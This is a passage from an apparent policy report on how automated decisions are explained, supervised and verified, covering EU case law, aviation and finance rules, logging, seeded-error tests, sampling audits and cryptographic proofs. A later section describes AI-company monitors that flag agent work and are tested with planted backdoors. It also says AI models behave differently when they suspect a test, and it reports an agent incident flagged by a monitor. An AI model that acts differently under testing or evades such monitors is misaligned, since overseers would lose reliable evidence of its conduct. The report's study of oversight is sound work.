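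In this dispute over a possibly unfaithful explanation, an Austrian court appointed an expert, who thought that CK needed her data, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data were given the same value. The expert thought she also needed a list of the scores that the company had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could verify this information. The court then asked the Court of Justice how much of this information EU law required.

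The GDPR lets people contest a decision that a machine has made alone, and the judges reasoned that people cannot do this properly without understanding the reasons for the decision. They therefore concluded that Article 15 gives "a genuine right to an explanation" of both the mechanism and its result. Their reasoning closely resembles Vredenburgh's argument that people need explanations to stand up for themselves, although the judges relied on the text and purpose of the GDPR rather than on a theory of institutions.

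The company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data in a concise and intelligible form, so a plausible account of how credit scoring usually works would not be enough. If CK's real assessment differed from the score she received, the company must explain the difference.

The judges did not require the company to hand over its algorithm, and they ruled that doing so would not satisfy the GDPR, because neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough. Sending a customer the weights of a neural network would therefore not comply. A company also may not refuse to explain a system because it is complicated, so one that cannot explain its neural network gets no exemption. The person must at least be able to understand which of their data the system used.

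The judgment suggests that the Austrian court could find it sufficient for the company to tell CK how far different personal data would have led to a different result. Suppose a company gives an applicant 25 points for her age, 15 for her address and 15 for her sex, a total of 55, and the contract requires 60. The company could truthfully tell her that an address in the next district would have earned her 25 points and the contract, so she would know what to dispute.

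But suppose that a man would have received 20 points for his sex. He would have got the contract with exactly 60 points, and a letter that mentioned only the applicant's address would leave this out. A company that reports only true counterfactuals can still choose which ones to report. The applicant has some protection, because she must be able to learn that the system used her sex, and can then ask what difference it made.

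Companies often refuse such requests, arguing that the answer would reveal trade secrets. Austrian law had generally excluded access in these cases, but the Court of Justice rejected such a rule. It held that a company that considers the information secret must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. An authority that has the formula can also check whether an explanation is faithful to it, which the affected person could not do without the formula.

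CK's case also shows how slowly such a right can work. An Austrian court found in October 2019 that the company owed her an explanation or a proper reason for withholding one, more than five years before the Luxembourg judgment. An explanation that takes years may help later customers, but it doesn't replace a supervisor who can correct a refusal the same day.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, combines duties to affected persons with duties of supervision. It covers "high-impact" systems in fields such as health care, hiring and lending. Businesses that provide these systems must arrange human management and supervision. They must also have a plan for explaining the final result, the main criteria behind it and, in outline, the training data. But the duty to explain applies only as far as is technically feasible. This gives providers of opaque systems an excuse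 that the Court of Justice rejected under the GDPR, although a regulator could interpret "feasible" strictly.

### When a human reviewer weakens the right

The GDPR's rules on automated decisions apply only to those based "solely" on automated processing. If an official makes the final decision on a claim, the claimant may lose the right to an explanation under these rules. That makes sense if the official has thought about the case and can explain a refusal. But if the official approves whatever the system recommends, the claimant may lose the law's protection against automated decisions even though no person has considered the case carefully.

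The Court of Justice has partly closed this loophole. In 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, it ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. But a deployer can still dispute how strongly its staff relied on a score, and a claimant cannot observe how they used it.

In Britain, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights argued for new legislation partly because AI decisions are hard to explain. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), followed ten sessions of oral evidence and over 70 written submissions, which included evidence about systems that profile prisoners and systems that flag workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause. The committee found that people often do not know AI is affecting them, and that the systems are too opaque for anyone to be sure why they produced a result.

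The Joint Committee on Human Rights states in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) that the "mere presence" of a person in the loop does not amount to meaningful involvement. UK data protection law gives people safeguards when a significant decision involves no meaningful human involvement, so a stricter definition of meaningful involvement would protect more people. The committee wants the rules to be clearer and stronger.

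Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, summarises the committee's view that review is meaningful when the reviewer is informed and independent enough to reach an objective view not simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, who is chief scientific adviser at a UK government department but writes in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer needs permission to act on that view, and enough time and practical power to do so.

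An official who reads a persuasive explanation before opening the file is better informed in one sense, but less independent. At MIT Solve, GPT-4's written rationales gave evaluators more information, but also made them agree with GPT-4 more often on matters of judgement. Cognitive forcing, which would have officials form their own view from the file first, might reduce this conflict between being informed and being independent.

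Crick also cites Green's review of 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. Green argues that many of them assume people can do tasks that the evidence suggests they cannot do reliably, and that the policies may give false reassurance about flawed systems. The experiments with supervisors support this worry. Organizations can easily satisfy a rule that merely requires a person to be involved, and such a rule is hard to enforce.

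Two American state laws from 2025, as described in Just Tech's *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age*, address whether a person takes part in a decision but not what that person should know. Virginia's law forbids AI to make critical criminal justice decisions without some "human involvement", and Kentucky's makes the need for human review depend on the risk or the use.

The UK committee recommends that organisations be required to tell people about any use of AI that could affect them significantly. *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the recommendation, which would also require "a full and comprehensible explanation of what it is being used for". This would explain the system's purpose but not the reasons for its decisions. A worker could learn that their employer uses AI to look for misconduct without learning why it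 picked them. Crick warns that even a general account of how a system works may not help someone understand what happened in their own case.

The committee's recommendations about regulators could matter more for safety. It found that UK regulators lack the power to test AI systems before release or to keep unacceptably risky ones off the market, so it proposes prior approval for high-risk systems and a new statutory body to oversee AI. The Boeing case shows why early access is valuable, but also that a regulator with the power to approve a product can still know too little about it. The committee's recommendations are not law, and ministers can reject all 20.

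### Two kinds of explanation in aviation

The AI Act applies only indirectly to most ships, cars and aircraft. Under the Act, EU institutions must take the requirements of Articles 13 and 14 into account when they write the rules for each sector. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has begun this work most visibly.

EASA has published its thinking on AI in successive issues of a concept paper. It places "AI operational explainability", which covers what a pilot or air traffic controller needs during the operation, in the chapter on human factors. The detail and timing of these explanations should suit the task. It places "development & post-ops AI explainability" in the chapter on assurance. This kind is for engineers, the authorities that certify a system, and investigators who have to work out afterwards what the system did.

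Operators and investigators need different explanations, but their needs are often mistakenly treated as the same. A manufacturer could explain a system well to one group and fail with the other, though Boeing did poorly with both in the case of MCAS.

EASA (2026) opened the third issue of the paper for comment until 12 August. Earlier issues covered AI that assists a person (level 1) and AI that works together with one (level 2). The new draft adds level 3, "advanced automation", in which the person may be far away or absent. Level 3 includes operations similar to the autonomous ship supervised from shore. An explanation cannot serve as a safeguard during a flight if nobody is present to read it, so more depends on what engineers and authorities establish beforehand.

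The concept paper is guidance, but EASA is preparing binding rules. *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reports that the agency proposed a first general framework in November 2025, meant to support systems that are "technically reliable and operationally understandable". A second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the framework to the separate branches of aviation. On its consultation page, EASA presents the first set of specifications as a response to the AI Act's high-risk chapter, which contains Articles 13 and 14.

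In a discussion paper for a 2026 meeting of the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency, EASA describes transparency as the information that users, organisations and authorities need to understand a system's function, limitations, assumptions and outputs. EASA does not regard explanation as valuable in itself, and says the amount should be "fit for the safety and operational context". EASA also warns that putting a person in the loop is not enough. The person needs a workable role, with training, alerts and the means to override the system and recover.

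This is close to the narrow reading of Article 14, but it goes further by assigning different information to different people. It could also let a designer justify showing the operator less. If displaying the software's reasoning delayed a pilot's response, as it slowed the navigators who had to understand a ship's manoeuvre, a manufacturer could argue that a shorter message was the better explanation for the pilot.

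### Accountability in finance

A bank's software may check millions of card payments a day for fraud, each in a fraction of a second. No supervisor can approve each of these decisions, even with an explanation. Some financial regulators have therefore become sceptical of the human in the loop. In *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, Alexander (2026) reported in May that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally, considered it more important to retain overall accountability than to keep a human in the loop.

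Accountability here means that someone answers for the results, whether or not anyone watched the individual decisions. British law already makes named senior managers responsible for their parts of a bank. A manager who must answer for thousands of wrongly blocked payments has a reason to find out which controls work. That manager is also free to choose automatic limits or regular testing over tired reviewers. This approach also avoids blaming a junior employee who had ten seconds to approve something they did not understand.

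Naming a senior manager as accountable does not remove the need for information. If Sterz and colleagues are right that a person without enough knowledge of the situation is not morally responsible for the outcome, a bank cannot create accountability just by naming someone. The manager may not need the reasons for any single payment, but does need to know how often the system fails, for whom, and who can switch it off. Customers whose accounts the bank has frozen still need an explanation, and they gain little from knowing that an executive is accountable.

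Canada's banking regulator takes a similar approach in Guideline E-23, which will apply to federally regulated banks and insurers from May 2027. Institutions must track their models, including AI models, rate the risk of each one, and apply stricter controls to riskier ones. They must consider a model's explainability as part of managing that risk, but the guideline sets no single standard of explanation, so a bank could accept an opaque model for a minor task and reject the same model for lending. Information about the models goes mainly to the institution's own reviewers and to the regulator.

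### One refused claim under three kinds of duty

The law treats explanation as a design requirement, a part of supervision and a right, but seldom as all three. EASA's proposals cover design and supervision but give passengers no right to an explanation. Finance regulators mostly leave design to the institution and hold it responsible for how it supervises its models. The GDPR gives the affected person a right to an explanation but specifies almost nothing about what a supervisor should see.

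All three apply together to the uses in Annex III of the AI Act. Suppose that in 2028 an official in an EU country refuses a benefit claim that software has flagged. The provider must have designed the system so that the official could interpret the flag and override it. The benefits office must have chosen a competent official and given them training and authority. The claimant can ask the office for the main elements of the decision. If the official merely accepted the flag, the claimant may also be entitled under the GDPR to learn the procedure and principles that the software actually applied.

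The claimant's entitlement to reasons is thus clearer than the official's, even though the official could have prevented the mistake. This is because a claimant can hardly contest a decision without knowing the grounds for it, while the experiments leave it uncertain whether seeing the software's reasons helps an official catch errors.

The claimant's right may also change what the official sees. An office that has to explain refusals needs a system that can produce explanations, which it can then show to the official with little extra effort. The law lets the office show them before the official decides, afterwards or not at all, so it can choose whichever leads to the fewest wrong refusals.

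The crew of a fishing boat struck by an autonomous ship would be in a weaker position. The GDPR gives them no right to an explanation, because the software made no decision based on their personal data, and Article 86 does not cover the ship's navigation system. They would have to rely on accident investigators, the courts and whatever the ship had recorded.

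## How outsiders can verify that automated decisions are appropriate

Investigators of a ship collision, courts reviewing a refused benefit claim, auditors and regulators all depend on records. None of them watched the system decide, and the provider may not want to show them the decision logic. They can still examine logs, test the supervisors, check a sample of decisions, or ask for a mathematical proof that the system followed a declared rule. "Appropriate" may mean correct, fair, or consistent with the rules the deployer had announced, and none of these methods covers all three.

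### What logs have to contain

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12* page. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, the logs should help identify situations in which the system may pose a risk or change substantially, help the provider monitor the system after the sale, and help the deployer monitor it in use. The listed purposes do not include explaining a decision to the person it affected. The duties in *Article 12* start on the same dates as those in Articles 13 and 14.

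The Act does not list the data to record. Providers have to work this out from the system's purpose and their own risk assessment, as appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* points out. Two draft standards are meant to help them. One of these, prEN 18229-1, a May 2026 draft by the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, has sections on events that point to hazards, events that may indicate a substantial modification, and events that help the deployer monitor the system. For remote biometric identification, it also covers the reference database, the input data and the people who reviewed the match.

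The other is ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), an international draft numbered 24970. Under this draft, log entries can come from the system's operation (such as a software error), automated monitoring (such as signs of bias) or human oversight. It also sets requirements for third-party access. According to its introduction, developers cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running. They may therefore not have thought to keep the right records before the first accident of a new kind.

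Often the organisation that has to explain a decision does not hold the evidence. In November 2026, Jankov and Piernot, in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, described AI-assisted decisions as chains of models, data sources, software services and human interventions, with different companies controlling different links. A deployer's own software often logs only what goes into an AI service and what comes out. For a refused benefit claim, the missing records could matter as follows:

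| Record | What an investigator could not establish without it |
|---|---|
| Model version | Whether the model that refused the claim is the one the provider tested |
| Prompt and configuration | Whether the office had instructed the system to be stricter |
| Retrieved documents | Whether the system read this claimant's payslip or somebody else's |
| Thresholds and later processing | Whether the score itself led to the refusal, or another program changed the result |
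| What the official saw and did, with times | Whether the official opened the file before approving the refusal |

The first four rows come from Jankov and Piernot. The last is closer to *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, which argues that many serious failures arise from unclear roles, poor delegation or lapses in oversight, and that ordinary system logs do not capture them. If the log shows that an official approved 200 refusals in ten minutes, an outsider can tell that the supervision was nominal without seeing the decision logic. But officials may not welcome such close surveillance, and they can learn to open files without reading them.

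With a complete log and a saved copy of the model, an auditor can rerun a decision with the person's nationality changed and see whether the result changes, even if nobody understands the network's weights. This is impossible if the provider has replaced a hosted model and kept no copy of the old one. A complete log does not prove that the decision was right. If the deployer holds the only copy of the log, it can delete embarrassing entries before anyone asks to see them.

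### Testing whether supervisors catch errors

An auditor can check a supervisor's working arrangements or the supervisor's performance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares the two approaches. To check working arrangements, the auditor uses a checklist, which covers whether the supervisor is trained, knows about automation bias and has a stop button. This takes little more than some documents and a visit, but a supervisor who meets every item may still miss most errors. And if the standards are vague, a deployer can justify almost any arrangement afterwards as the best possible one.

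Empirical testing means watching supervisors at work and counting the errors they catch and the overrides they get right. It requires people who know how to run such studies, and the results from one workplace may not apply to another. It is also unclear how often to repeat the test, and whether to do so after a software update or a change of staff. Langer and colleagues suggest combining checklists with empirical tests, using the tests where a checklist does not give a clear result. That saves money, but a deployer with its paperwork in order would pass the checklist and avoid the test even if its supervisors were inattentive.

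The most direct empirical test uses seeded errors, which are known mistakes that a tester plants among real cases. The tester needs permission to insert cases and a record of the supervisor's responses, but not the decision logic. If a supervisor's true correct rejection rate is *r*, the chance of catching all of *n* seeded errors is *r*ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is above some value *r*₀, the tester needs enough errors that a supervisor at *r*₀ would catch them all no more than 5% of the time:

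*r*₀ⁿ ≤ 0.05

| Catch rate to demonstrate | Seeded errors needed if the supervisor misses none | Seeded errors needed if the supervisor misses one |
|---|---|---|
| Above 80% | 14 | 22 |
| Above 90% | 29 | 46 |
| Above 95% | 59 | 93 |
| Above 99% | 299 | 473 |

A short test that allows no misses is hard even for good supervisors. Someone who catches 90% of errors has only a 23% chance of catching all 14 errors in the test. A longer test that allows some misses is fairer.

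A supervisor who overruled everything would catch every seeded error, so the tester also has to measure the hit rate *h*, the share of right decisions that the supervisor leaves unchanged. By the same arithmetic, a supervisor must leave 149 right decisions in a row unchanged to show that *h* is above 98%. With *h* at exactly 98%, the operator in the worked example at the start had to catch 38% of the errors to break even.

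### What airports have learned from planted threats

Airports have used seeded errors for years. Their X-ray machines project images of guns, knives and bombs into pictures of real luggage and record whether the officer screening the bags notices. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million such images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the screeners' scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security.

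Screeners who spotted more of the fake items were also more likely to find the real ones, so scores on the fakes do measure something useful. But screeners found only 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for the fakes. Buser and colleagues warn that a screener who scores 90% on the fakes should not be expected to find 90% of actual threats.

They also found that comparing individuals takes many planted images. After about 100 per screener, around 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people rather than chance. Reaching 90% took an average of 481. These numbers are higher than most in the table because ranking people takes more evidence than showing that one person clears a threshold. An office that planted one error per official each working day would need about five months to reach 100, and should not discipline anyone based on the first few weeks' results.

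Some fakes are too easy to recognise. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 X-ray images containing projected threat items. They judged about a third of the images to contain a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The proportion was 65% for items projected onto loose things in a tray and 8% for items projected onto a bag. Planted benefit claims could also be recognisable, for instance if several shared a phone number.

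Seeded errors may also help supervisors catch the rare mistakes they tend to miss. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked 102 students to look for a T among Ls. Only one display in ten contained a T. When the researchers added displays with a T and told students afterwards whether they had found it, the students also found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, with hardly any more false alarms. In a second experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit was greater for the target the researchers planted more often.

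If an office tests its officials by planting only mismatched payslips in the cases they review, the officials may get better at noticing mismatched payslips but no better at noticing discrimination. The measured rate at which officials catch errors also applies only while the testing continues, because they will probably become less alert again once they stop encountering planted errors.

### Errors that the system and the supervisor share

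The system's own errors may be harder to catch than seeded ones, because some situations are difficult for everybody. A small boat in heavy rain may escape both the ship's software and an operator who watches the same radar picture. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, applies an older theory of this problem to AI systems that write, defend and test software. Let *b* be the chance that the system makes an error in a given situation and *t* the chance that the checker misses it. The share of decisions in which an error gets through is then

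E[*b*·*t*] = E[*b*]·E[*t*] + Cov(*b*, *t*)

where E is the average over all situations. The covariance, Cov, is positive if the system tends to make errors where the checker tends to miss them.

Suppose half of a ship's encounters happen in rain. The software chooses wrongly in 9% of the rainy encounters and 1% of the clear ones, and the operator misses 50% of errors in rain and 10% in clear weather. Errors then get through in 2.3% of encounters. Multiplying the average error rate (5%) by the average miss rate (30%) gives only 1.5%, because it ignores that most errors happen in rain, when the operator misses more of them. A tester who seeded errors evenly across rainy and clear encounters would report a catch rate of 70%, while the operator catches only 54% of the software's own errors.

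Ghanem proposes measuring whether a reviewer and the system fail independently by dividing the reviewer's miss rate on the system's own errors by the miss rate on independently seeded ones. A ratio of 1 would mean that they do, and here it is 46% / 30%, or about 1.5. A person who reads the system's verdict before forming a view is no longer independent of it, which gives deployers another reason to ask officials for their own judgement first.

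To calculate this ratio, an auditor has to know about real errors that supervisors missed. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies record, for each defect in AI-generated work, whether a person had reviewed it and whether the defect was found during the review, afterwards or only in use. These records will still omit defects that nobody discovers.

AI companies may soon have to show how well this kind of checking works, because people there now review very little of what AI agents do. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) reports that automated monitors at Anthropic flag roughly 100,000 records of agents' work each week, and that people review about 50 of them. The paper recommends that companies tell the government what share of deliberately planted flaws, such as a hidden back door in code, gets past both the monitors and the human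 reviewers.

This is a better measure than the reviewers' catch rate because it also counts flaws that no person saw. According to Pistillo and colleagues, outside testers have seeded flaws to test automated monitors, but nobody has published a comparable test of the human reviewers behind them. Pistillo and colleagues add that such tests probably overstate real detection, since people and AI models both behave differently when they suspect a test.

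### Checking a random sample of decisions

An auditor can also ignore the supervisor and check the final decisions. This requires a random sample and enough information about each case to judge it independently. If the true error rate is *e*, the chance that *n* sampled decisions contain no error is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. For an error rate of 0.1%, this drops below 5% at 2,995 decisions. An auditor who checks that many and finds no error can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 0.1%. This holds whether the decisions came from a neural network, a points system or a clerk. If the auditor finds one error, the sample has to grow to about 4,740 decisions, with no further errors, to support the same conclusion.

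At 20 minutes per case, checking 2,995 claims takes about 1,000 hours. A national benefits agency can spare that much staff time, and the check gives reliabilists such as Durán and Jongsma much of the evidence they ask for. If the auditor also records what the system recommended before the official saw the case, they can compare the accuracy of the recommendations with that of the final decisions and see directly whether supervision helped.

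A sample with no errors can still miss a problem that affects few people. If 2% of claimants are self-employed, the sample contains only about 60 of them. If those 60 decisions contain no errors, the auditor can conclude only that the error rate for this group is below about 5%, which is 50 times the overall limit. An auditor who worries about a particular group has to sample it separately.

The result also applies only to the conditions that produced the sample. Suppose an auditor checks a ship's manoeuvres in summer and finds an error rate close to zero. In winter, 5% of encounters happen in fog, and the software gets 4% of those wrong. Those errors alone bring the overall error rate to 0.2%, twice the limit, although nobody has changed the software. A new law or a new kind of fraud can raise a benefits system's error rate in the same way. Deployers can reduce this risk by sampling continuously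 and treating each software update as a new system, but an audit can only detect a change after it has happened.

Sampling fails more fundamentally when people disagree about the right decision. If two experienced officials disagree about one claim in twenty, a sample of 2,995 contains about 150 disputed cases, and the measured error rate depends almost entirely on whose judgement is used. Fairness raises the same difficulty because, as Langer and colleagues note, it has several definitions that a system cannot satisfy all at once. Someone must choose a definition before an audit can measure how the system performs on it. In other cases nobody can find out what the right decision was, as in Lazar's example of a defendant whom a judge keeps in jail because of a prediction.

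*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) objects to relying on output checks for AI agents, which carry out long series of actions. Reviewers of the final output cannot reliably catch agents' errors, and developers cannot list every possible sequence of actions to test beforehand. The paper concludes that people must supervise agents while they work. The objection is sound where an agent can do irreversible damage on the way to an acceptable result, such as by deleting records. But where people review 50 of 100,000 flagged records, live supervision would cover even fewer of them than sampling does.

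### Proving that a secret rule was applied

Providers often refuse access because their rule or model is a trade secret. In CK's case, the Court of Justice responded by letting an authority or a judge examine the secret. Cryptography can sometimes make that examination unnecessary. *Accountable Algorithms*, a 2017 law review article by Kroll and colleagues, describes how a deployer could prove, without publishing its rule, that it had applied the same fixed rule to everyone.

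For the benefits office that uses points to decide which claims to investigate, it would work like this:

1. Before any claims arrive, the office combines its rule with a long random number and puts both through a hash function, a program that turns any file into a short string of characters. It publishes the string. This is a cryptographic commitment. Nobody can work out the rule from the string, and the office cannot later find a different rule that produces the same string.
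2. The office applies the rule to a claim and tells the claimant the result and the data it used.
3. It computes a zero-knowledge proof of the following statement: "I know a rule and a random number that produce the published string, and this rule, applied to these data, gives this result."
4. The claimant or an auditor runs a public program that accepts or rejects the proof.

The proof can convince people without revealing the points because of a property of polynomials, which are expressions such as 3*x*² + 2*x* + 1. The office writes every step of the calculation as an equation, including the one that adds up the claimant's points, and encodes all the values in polynomials. If any step is wrong, two polynomials that should be equal will differ. Two different polynomials of degree *d* can agree at no more than *d* values of *x*, so comparing them at one random value is enough. With a degree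 of one million and about 2¹²⁸ possible values, a false calculation would pass less than once in 10³² attempts. The office also mixes random numbers into the polynomials to hide the rule itself.

The claimant can then be sure that the office did not invent a stricter rule after seeing the claim. An auditor can also have the deployer publish a commitment string for each day's log, so that anyone can detect a later deletion. Kroll and colleagues also apply the idea to the US diversity visa lottery, whose 2011 results the government cancelled because a programming error had made the draw non-random. The government could commit to a secret random number in advance and combine it with numbers from the public, so that nobody could steer the draw.

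Proofs are practical for a points system but require much more computing for a large AI model, which may perform billions of multiplications for each word. Sun, Li and Zhang's *zkLLM*, from 2024, could prove a run of a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. In 2025, *zkPyTorch* reported taking about 150 seconds to prove each token, or fragment of a word, from a version of Llama 3 with eight billion parameters. At that speed, the proof for a letter of 500 tokens would take about 21 hours. *ZKTorch*, another system from 2025, was up to six times faster than an earlier general-purpose tool. The computing required is falling quickly, but the largest models have hundreds of billions of parameters or more.

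Deployers could also prove only a sample of their decisions. If a deployer commits to all its decisions before an auditor picks 299 at random, and it used a different model for 1% of them, it would escape detection only 5% of the time.

Such a proof shows that decisions are consistent, but not that they are appropriate. The Dutch tax administration could have proved that it applied the same risk model to every application, and the model would still have used nationality. A proof also does not establish the quality of the data. MCAS acted as its designers had specified, but on a false sensor reading. Nor would a valid proof satisfy the right to an explanation, because it does not tell a claimant why the office refused the claim.

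The office could prove something more useful, for example that the result would have been the same if the claimant had a different nationality. But somebody has to decide which properties matter, and proving this one would not rule out discrimination through their place of birth.

### Audits, incident reports and safety cases

These tests all depend on someone having the power to require them. The law firm Morrison Foerster reports in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* that the state's SB 315, from July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models. The audits start in 2028, but the law would not require a benefits office that buys a scoring system, or a shipping company, to commission an audit.

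An independent auditor can see confidential material that the public cannot, but only as much as the law or the contract allows. Pistillo and colleagues describe what they consider the most extensive independent assessment of AI research at frontier companies so far. A planned check of how much computing power went to safety was dropped midway, and redactions hid most of the decisive evidence from readers, who therefore have to trust the assessors.

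Incident reports give regulators information about failures in use. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, New York will require large developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours from January 2027, and California already requires reports within 15 days. A regulator can learn a lot from such a report without seeing the decision logic. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, the delay came after the problem was noticed. A monitoring system flagged an AI agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the company stopped the run only 2.5 hours after that.

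A company can report only the incidents it notices, so one with poor monitoring may look safer than one with good monitoring. A count of incidents is also hard to interpret without knowing how many decisions the system made. Accident investigators have more power to obtain records and no product to defend, but they start work after the harm has occurred and study only a few cases.

A safety case is an argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, announced that the company had introduced them. For an autonomous ship, the argument might run as follows:

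1. The software chooses the wrong manoeuvre in no more than 0.5% of encounters on this route.
2. Operators stop at least 80% of the wrong manoeuvres in time.
3. So no more than 0.1% of encounters end with an uncorrected error.

An outsider can test the first claim with an outcome audit and the second with seeded errors. The conclusion also depends on operators catching 80% of the software's own errors, including those in the rain, which an outsider can check with Ghanem's ratio. It doesn't account for good manoeuvres that operators overrule. Any reader can see these gaps once the argument is written down.

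The developer still chooses the claims and the evidence, and may choose the reviewers too. Boeing's assumption about its pilots was a claim like the second one, and the tests used to support it left out the alarms. A regulator reviewing a safety case should ask for a realistic test of every assumption about what a person will do.

### Whether a named supervisor is evidence

Many organisations give outsiders no way to test whether automated decisions are appropriate, and say only that there is a "human in the loop". In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) compare this to greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate how good their products are for the environment. They argue that the phrase makes a system sound safe without specifying what the person sees, when they can intervene or whether their interventions have any effect.

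They support this with a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of over a hundred studies, in which people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combining them reduced accuracy where the AI was better than the people and improved it where the AI was not, which fits the formula for supervised accuracy. Wilson and colleagues have not measured how often organisations use the phrase misleadingly, but they propose surveys and workplace studies that could.

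Gaube and colleagues also say that oversight can become symbolic and create an illusion of control, so they define oversight as effective when it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. On this definition, naming a supervisor does not by itself show that oversight is effective, but supervision can still be worth having if someone shows that it reduces harm.

Deployers and auditors can use one proposed template to record who supervises a system, what information and authority that person has, and how they are supposed to intervene. It has been tried on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, it showed that two people shared the job of supervising, so each might leave the responsibility to the other. An auditor can find such flaws by reading the completed template, without access to the decision logic.

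But a completed template can become another form of humanwashing if nobody measures the results. When a vendor promises that a person checks every decision, a buyer can ask how many planted errors that person caught last month and how many correct decisions they overruled.
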